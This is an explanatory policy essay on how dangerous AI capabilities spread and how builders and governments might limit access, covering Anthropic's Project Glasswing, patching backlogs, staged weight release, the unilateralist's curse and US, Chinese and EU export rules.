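*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five stages: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Release policies and safeguards act on the first two stages, while adaptation assumes the capability will spread and acts on the other three.

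| Type of measure | Against an attack on essential computer systems | Against an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make the attack harder or riskier to attempt | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend: stop the attempt from causing the first harm | Faster patching, shared warnings | Vaccines that work against whole families of viruses |
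| Remedy: limit the damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the power grid | Early detection of outbreaks, stored masks, spare vaccine factories |

The hacking examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, and most of the biological ones come from Toner. Few of these examples involve AI. The same is true in politics, where several countries have rerun elections after finding serious irregularities. Rerunning an election works whether or not AI generated the deception.

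Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating three steps: assess the risks, find and compare responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. The last step can be very slow. After the harms of smoking were well understood, governments took decades to act on them.

Adaptation also protects people against stolen or leaked models and closed models whose safeguards fail. But hospitals and water companies have to pay for most of it, while the builder that publishes a model gets the credit and some of the revenue.

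### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, so on April 7, 2026 it offered the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

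Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw, in a security library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached a real bank. The library's developers have since patched it.

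In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, this time including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose partners whose software supports many others. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A model of this class reached the general public on June 9, 63 days after Glasswing began. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the version for partners, but separate programs check for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

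Only a week before the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards as strong as it needed. Anthropic may just have been finishing them, but the timing shows how much a staged release depends on the builder's own judgement of when the next stage is safe.

Unrestricted access took longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, was available for download by November 5, about seven months after Glasswing began. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and Moonshot published this one within about five.

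### More flaws than anyone can fix

Vulnerabilities in open-source software were found much faster than they were fixed. The table combines May figures from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* with a later public tally by Anthropic (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to developers | Projects | Known patches | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
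| May 22 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, developers received six or seven new reports for every patch Anthropic learned of. At that rate of patching, fixing the remaining flaws would take almost four years.

The actual situation is probably somewhat better, because developers fix some flaws without announcing it and many of the reports were recent. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged in May that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Volunteers do much of the work, and some of them asked the company to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports from other people.

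Delay in repairing a flaw can also make it more dangerous. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If the developers miss the 90-day deadline, attackers can read about the flaw before it is repaired.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic later offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for AI that can find flaws and write patches, but someone who knows the software still has to check that a patch doesn't break it.

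### Did the restriction make sense?

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to promote its product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished discovery (finding a weakness in a program) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack).

Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in the second. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and put the model seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both scored near the maximum.

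The evidence on discovery was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so the rise may reflect that spending as much as the AI's skill. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. When Mythos Preview searched curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools.

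These findings make the restriction look more reasonable. The skill that improved most was the one attackers need to turn a flaw into a break-in. Defenders without Mythos Preview could do much of the search for flaws with models already on sale, so they lost less than the size of the improvement suggests. They did lose a way to avoid checking false alarms, because a model that can build a working attack can prove that a flaw is real.

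Early access seems to work best when it comes with money and staff. If spending explains much of the rise in discoveries, a government could have paid for a similar search before Mythos, using older models.

### Who is left out

After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 partners. Anthropic wrote at the time that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which means that at most about one in a thousand of them had access.

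Anthropic has since let others apply for access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October 6, covering Mythos models as well as weaker ones. Users who have not applied can still check their own code for flaws, repair known ones and sort security alerts. But Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis, which Hugging Face needed during the July break-in.

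Applicants use an online portal, and there is little public information about how Anthropic decides. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom the filters blocked one morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. It suggests that the company may look for published work connected to a known organisation. That is one person's experience of an earlier version of the programme. But if the suggestion is right, beginners and people who work alone will find it harder to get approved, including some of the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

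Other people are excluded for different reasons:

- The programme requires a paid plan.
- Mythos models normally require customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which some organisations cannot accept. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* promises an alternative that stores the data on the customer's own systems.
- Foreign users depend on the American government. When it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in mid-June, the order first covered foreign nationals wherever they were, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations first.

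OpenAI also supports defenders through a programme called Daybreak and special versions of its models, such as GPT-6 Cyber. In the spring of 2026, it differed from Anthropic mainly in that it put GPT-5.5 on general sale, while Anthropic did not do the same with Mythos Preview. No disaster followed, but that is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had also gone on general sale, because it was considerably better at building attacks.

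Giving access to more defenders also means giving it to more impostors. If one in every 10,000 approved organisations intends harm, there is about a 2% chance that a group of 200 includes at least one, while a group of 200,000 would include about 20. A builder that has not released the model's weights can at least cut off the impostors it discovers.

Warnings can reach everyone who doesn't have access to a new capability. Martin reported that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said AI would transform hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". A small hospital can act on a warning like that without using Mythos, if it has someone to do the work.

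### Publishing weights in stages

Staged access can also end with the builder publishing the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that builders open a model in proportion to the evidence that it is safe. Government testing institutes would agree on the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and on how to test for them. Before publishing, the builder would make a "safety case", which sets out precise claims about the model, the evidence for each claim and the argument connecting the evidence to the claims.

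Such a scheme could have three tiers. Builders would publish weak or thoroughly tested models immediately. They would hold back stronger ones until defences were in place or equally capable models were public. They would keep the most dangerous models on their own servers and give access only to verified users. The removable modules described earlier would let a single model cover two tiers.

Builders already delay the spread of some capabilities by publishing only their older or weaker models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI also postponed its first open-weight model since GPT-2 to do more safety tests. But most of these delays are timed to suit the builder's business. A delay helps defenders more if it lasts until they have finished a particular task, such as patching the flaws the model can find, rather than until a preset date. Some organisations will never finish, however, so the builder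 would have to decide how many unprotected ones it is willing to accept.

A less careful builder can also undo a careful one's work. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. That score does not prove that R1 was as dangerous in biology, but without common tests nobody could say whether it was.

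### Building defences faster

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that societies speed up technologies that favour defence. He called this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, and contrasted it both with speeding up all technology and with slowing AI down. Typical examples are clean indoor air, better vaccines and software that is secure by design.

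Such defences keep working after a model's weights are public, and they don't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous. For example, many serious software flaws come from mistakes in handling memory. Programmers can hunt for these mistakes one at a time or rewrite the program in a language that prevents most of them. Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview can help with such rewriting, which would protect a program against flaws that nobody has found yet.

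Bernardi and colleagues, citing Buterin, recommend that governments encourage AI companies to develop and share defensive systems. They add that the lag could help defenders, because the best closed models might find and repair flaws before widely available models can exploit them. This is the favourable case in the earlier formula for zero-days, where only defenders have the strong tool.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Some technologies, such as tools for finding flaws, help attackers as well as defenders. Markets also tend to underpay for protection that everyone shares. For example, a company that cleans the air in its offices pays the whole cost, but some of the benefit goes to people its workers would otherwise have infected. Governments would therefore have to fund or require much of this work.

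### Is six months long enough?

Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, and a builder elsewhere publishes comparable weights six months later. The time a defender has to spare is:

time to spare = length of the window − delay before the defender hears − time the defence takes

A company that learns of the danger after two months and needs two months to act finishes with two months to spare, but one that needs a year to build its defence finishes eight months late. In the table, the times for equipment and for stockpiles and screening are rough assumptions, and the others come from cases in 2020 or 2026.

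| Defence | Time it takes | Ready after six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting an exposed system from the internet | Hours to weeks | Yes |
| Patching one serious flaw and giving users time to install the patch | About two months | Yes |
| Patching thousands of flaws in open-source software | Almost four years at the 2026 rate | No |
| Replacing old hospital or factory equipment | Two to ten years | No |
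| Storing masks, or making DNA sellers screen orders | Six months to two years | Only if work starts at once |
| Developing a vaccine against a new virus | 11 months for Covid-19 | No |

The window is therefore long enough for well-run organisations to protect modern software if somebody tells them in time. In 2026 the first Glasswing partners had seven months before K3.1 Pro's weights were public, while an organisation that first got a Mythos model through the October programme had about one month.

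A hospital cannot replace every old scanner in six months, but it can take the scanners off the internet in that time. Some machines become less useful when disconnected. The NCSC made a similar recommendation on December 1. According to KBY Technologies, it wants organisations to replace or remove any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume in the meantime that attackers may already be inside.

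Developing and producing a new vaccine takes longer than the window before a capability spreads, and a longer window would barely help. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about eleven months later, in December. Manufacturers then needed many more months to make enough doses. Even if the window were a year, a government that learned of the capability two months in would have only ten months left, a month too few to get a vaccine authorised at that pace.

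Nobody can start developing a vaccine against a particular virus before knowing what it is. The 11 months for a Covid-19 vaccine began once the virus had been sequenced. For an engineered virus, they might not begin until the first patients appeared, long after the model's release. In biology, a delay before release is therefore useful only for preparing the broad defences described earlier, such as masks and clean air, and for building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Until these defences and factories exist, a short delay protects much less against a biological attack than against hacking. This is a reason to withhold dangerous biological abilities for longer or to leave them out of public models altogether.

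Windows can also overlap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, came out in early September 2026, while many organisations were still patching the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. If open-weight models follow four to six months behind, as the figures behind the NCSC's advice suggest, they will match Astra between early January and early March 2027. An organisation that had done nothing by early December may have as little as a month left, though a shortage of chips in China might delay the open-weight models.

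## Can builders and governments agree to limit access?

An agreement to keep a dangerous capability from the public must include almost every builder who could publish it, because one release is enough to make it public. In 2026 more than a thousand AI employees asked for the means to slow development, and the American and Chinese governments both looked for ways to control who gets advanced models. An American order led Anthropic to switch off two closed models the same day. No government can switch off weights that people have already downloaded, so an agreement has to take effect before publication. It would also have to include China, whose builders publish the strongest open-weight models.

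### The most optimistic builder decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines decisions that any member of a group can take alone. It assumes that everyone wants what is best for the world and makes an honest but imperfect estimate of what an action would do. If the action would be harmful, most members will see that and hold back, and the one who goes ahead will be whoever overrated it most. Similarly, the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

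Suppose ten builders have each trained a model with the same dangerous ability. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each builder has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If p is that chance, N is the number of builders, and they judge independently, then:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

The chance would be 27% with three builders and 88% with twenty. Training gets cheaper every year, so the number of builders tends to grow, and twenty companies may later have a capability that two careful ones could keep to themselves today.

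Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the 1970s. Probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy shut the public out of decisions about nuclear policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

This theory assumes that no builder is greedy or reckless. Real builders gain customers and staff by publishing, which gives them a reason to believe that a model is safe. But their mistakes are not fully independent, because they use similar tests and read the same research. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the risk would be 10%, so their actual risk lies between 10% and the 65% that applies when mistakes are independent.

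### When the curse does not apply

Caution is sometimes a mistake. If publishing the model would do more good than harm, but each of the ten builders has only a 10% chance of seeing this, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of them will publish it and the public will benefit. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a good deal of progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* starts from that concession.

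Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. One such failure was Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which he thought could do little harm. History is a fair guide for most AI models, whose harms are limited, but a much weaker one for a model that could help cause a pandemic, since no past dissenter's mistake did as much harm as that could.

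Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem. If each of ten builders could veto a harmless release, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one would block it would be 65%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five countries can stop a resolution.

The curse also weakens when builders learn from each other's choices, even if they never talk. A builder that wants to publish should ask why nobody else has, since the others may have seen a danger that it missed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives an example in which 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time whether something is safe to publish. If they all reason this way, each person who thinks it is safe should publish with a probability of only about 15%. The table shows the results.

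| How the 15 decide | Chance that something harmful comes out | Chance that something good stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | Almost zero |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning helps, but voting helps far more. AI builders also find each other's silence hard to interpret. OpenAI may keep a model closed because the model is dangerous or because the company wants to sell subscriptions, and Moonshot cannot tell which. Builders would learn more from each other's test results than from guessing at each other's reasons.

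Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group can also defer to an existing institution or create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to this until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. But the microbiologists were colleagues in one field, and they had far less to lose by waiting than an AI company with investors would. National laws have a different weakness. They move the unilateralist's curse from individual actors to countries, because the country that thinks best of a risky technology is the one most likely to allow it.

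### What makes rivals cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, asked when competing AI companies would cooperate, by which they meant keeping to a shared safety standard. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything else.

Imagine two builders deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model. For each of them, *a* is the value of both withholding, *b* of being the only one to withhold, *c* of being the only one to publish, and *d* of both publishing. If *p* is the chance that the other withholds, a builder does better by withholding when:

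p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

As long as *a* is larger than *c* and *d* is larger than *b*, this is the same as:

p > (d − b) / (a − c + d − b)

In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to race, the four values were 10, 0, 8 and 4, so each side had to be at least two-thirds sure of the other. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

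| Condition | What it means here | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to withhold | p rises |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both withhold | a rises from 10 to 12 |
| Low exposure | Withholding alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 2 |
| Low advantage | Publishing alone gains less | c falls from 8 to 6 |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if both publish | d falls from 4 to 2 |

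Any one of the last four changes lowers the trust a builder needs from 67% to 50%. Low exposure and low advantage together lower it to 33%, and all four together lower it to zero. Governments can bring about some of these changes. For example, fining builders for publishing without a test reduces *c*, as does making them pay for the damage their models do. Without such rules, the market puts little pressure on builders, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and many of the victims would not be customers.

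Other industries have tried to police themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear plant operators inspect each other through an industry body, and experts generally consider this scheme more successful than a similar one among chemical companies. Askell and colleagues suggest the nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

Agreements not to publish weights are easier to monitor than agreements to slow down training, because everyone can see a breach on the day it happens, whereas a secret training run may go unnoticed for months. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate next time. But the punishment comes after the weights are out, so it works better against a series of slightly risky releases than against a single disastrous one.

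Competition law is another obstacle because it exists to prevent agreements that hurt customers. If companies that sell closed models agreed to keep free ones off the market, their customers would pay more. The companies could defend the agreement more easily if it covered only models that had failed a specific safety test run by someone outside the companies.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

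The statement's premise is that leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

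This was a sensible request under the five conditions. The many signatures, some from senior executives, are good evidence of a shared downside, since people rarely ask for limits on their own work unless they fear the alternative. Trust is harder to establish because signers give up little by signing. If builders could reliably check what other companies are doing, they could act on evidence instead of trust.

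The condition most clearly missing was low exposure, meaning that a company could slow down without losing much if its rivals did not. Axios wrote that the industry's leaders were coming to agree that they might need to slow down soon, but that no company could risk doing so alone. OpenAI accepted that risk in August, when it paused some of its training without a matching promise from Anthropic.

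The statement by itself would do little to limit the release of open weights. Its signatories want control over the speed of development, which is separate from who gets the resulting models. Some of their employers had supported open weights in an industry letter four days earlier, and a company can want both without contradiction. The statement also came from employees of American companies, while the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish many of the best open-weight models. If four of the ten builders in the first example agreed to follow a majority vote and the other six did not, there would still be a 47% chance that at least one of the six published.

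If only American builders slowed down, there would be less time to prepare for each new model they built. Chinese builders would keep catching up while the American frontier advanced more slowly, so their open-weight models would arrive sooner after the closed ones. The world would face fewer new dangers per year but have less warning of each. The slowdown could still be worthwhile if defenders used it to catch up on old problems, such as the thousands of unpatched flaws in open-source software.

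### Eighteen days without Fable

The American government had already shown that it could restrict access to a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could get access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to the service of providing access to them.

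*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality at login. A rule aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government did not publish the order, which made it hard for other builders to know whether they might be next.

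The department later let Anthropic restore access for selected partners, and on June 30 it withdrew the licence requirement completely. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the episode lasted 18 days.

The day after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence with almost no conditions and advertised it as a model without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own as free of "the risk of export controls". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, considers all three announcements responses to the American order. Training a model takes too long for the order to have influenced more than the timing and advertising, but these show what the builders thought customers were worried about.

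Some critics conclude that American caution helps China. *Model Panic*, from R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, says GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. But in AISI's tests GLM-5.2 was still months behind in hacking, the ability that had worried Washington. So the order did keep foreigners from a level of hacking ability they could not download, though only for 18 days. There is no public evidence that the order prevented an attack.

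Awkwardly, this kind of control worked on the models that came with filters, monitoring and account bans, because those models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The same letter would have achieved nothing if it had been sent to Z.ai a day after the company published GLM-5.2.

### What China is considering

Chinese officials were worried too. In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank on security policy. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, another American think tank, compared China's response to the US Commerce Department's action in June. Officials in both countries had become concerned about AI's hacking ability.

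But China has strong reasons to keep publishing open models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open weights help make up for the country's shortage of compute, which leading Chinese founders say has left it about two years behind the United States. Chinese chipmakers can also design their products around open models. Cheung and Wang expect a three-level system in which builders could publish basic models freely, the government would review the most advanced ones for security, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

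A draft published on October 16 fits that prediction fairly well. The commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and alter malicious software by themselves. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives the main terms:

- Foreigners can keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and paid interfaces.
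- Deploying a model abroad may need approval if it contains restricted technology.
- Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, is outside the controls.
- Companies that export open-source technology would get a simpler licence.

According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, China would ban all exports of a few technologies. These include the core technology of models trained on important national secrets, and of AI agents that serve the military or essential infrastructure.

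The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order. The order restricted access to a hosted service, which Anthropic could have withdrawn at any time. The draft would not restrict hosted services, but it would control transfers of the technology. If the aim is to prevent misuse, it makes more sense to be strict about transfers, because they can't be undone. The Chinese approach also has a commercial advantage, since foreigners who can't download a model may pay to use it.

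How strict the rules will be depends on how officials define restricted technology and how readily they grant licences. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, during the public consultation, even though the model is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, takes the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but has chosen not to for now.

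### Europe's conditional exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats open-weight models more leniently than closed ones. Builders who publish a model under a free licence, with its weights and a description of its design, do not have to write some of the technical documents that others must provide. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk". Builders of any such model, open or closed, must test it for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

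The law presumes systemic risk when a builder has used more than 10^25 calculations for training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token. For a model like Kimi K3, with about 104 billion active parameters, that means:

10^25 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Builders of large models often train on that much text or more, so the strict rules probably cover the models that matter most here. But a threshold based on compute becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a builder could train an equally capable model two years later with about a thirty-sixth of the compute and stay well below the threshold. European officials can also do little about a foreign builder with no business in Europe, and they can't delete copies that Europeans have already made.

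### What a ban could reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points. There are four obvious candidates:

| Where the rule applies | Whom it binds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Builders in the country with the rule | Foreign builders, leaks and theft |
| Download sites | Companies such as Hugging Face | Other sites and private copies |
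| Companies that rent out chips or run models | Their customers | Hosts abroad, and models small enough to run at home |
| Businesses that use AI | Those that obey the law | Criminals and foreign attackers |

The ban on Chinese open-weight models that some American officials reportedly considered in July was of the fourth kind, which does the least to reduce misuse. Amodei rejected it partly for that reason in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. Such a ban might still keep a hidden fault in a foreign model out of essential systems, or protect American builders' sales. It would also hinder defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in.

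Rules for hosting companies could do more, at least for the largest models. Few people own the eight top-end chips needed to run the full Kimi K3, so most would have to rent them, and a government could require hosts to check who their customers are. But a customer can rename or alter a model, and a host that only rents out the machine may not know what is running on it. Such rules also become less effective as models small enough to run on an ordinary computer improve.

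Only a rule that applies before publication (the first row) can keep a capability from spreading at all, and it needs the cooperation of every country where someone can train a model with that capability.

### Are weights a form of speech?

An American rule against publishing weights could fail in court, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and judges are especially reluctant to let the government stop somebody from publishing. In 1979 the government obtained a court order blocking an article on the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The magazine then published the article. Secrecy failed because somebody else had worked out the same thing, which is also why it often fails in AI.

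In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear that this reasoning covers model weights, which people download to run a model rather than to learn what its developer thinks. Even if weights count as speech, the government could restrict them if it had a strong enough reason and the restriction went no further than necessary. A ban on models that tests showed could help people make biological weapons would therefore be more likely to survive in court than a ban on every Chinese model.

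Export law has so far not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted any that were public, as the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. Perversely, the exemption let a builder escape the controls by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later. Cheung and Wang think China's support for open weights takes advantage of the United States' lack of legal tools to regulate them.

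### Countries without their own models

Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model, and since the June order their governments have had good reason to want models that no foreign government can switch off. Other countries might see an agreement between the United States and China to stop publishing the strongest models as two rich suppliers closing a market.

But open weights do not make a country independent. Another Lawfare article compares them to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to rely on one supplier's network, and needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The article argues that weights, too, are of little use without chips, data centres and other technology. The comparison is imperfect because a country can keep using a downloaded model for free and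 switch to another builder's more easily than it could replace a phone network. But it would still depend on foreigners for the next model. The start-ups and research institutions that The Straits Times describes as dependent on Chinese models discovered this in October, when Beijing published its draft.

These countries could undermine an agreement by hosting models that others had banned, so the agreement would have to offer them something. Builders could publish their older and safer models, guarantee hosted access to the rest, and promise that no government would cut off that access without warning. This would increase what Askell and colleagues call the shared upside. The guarantee would be hard to believe after what happened in June, unless several countries had data centres that could run the models.

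China and the United States have agreed that humans will keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up regular talks on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. These arrangements don't limit what anyone may publish, but they could make a later agreement easier, because each side would get practice reporting its failures to the other and would see whether the other does the same.

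An agreement between two governments could work for a while. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly allowing a dangerous release, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them does, compared with 65% for ten governments. But as training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to build such models, and the agreement will need to include their governments too. The first two could use the time before then to prepare defences or bring others into the agreement.
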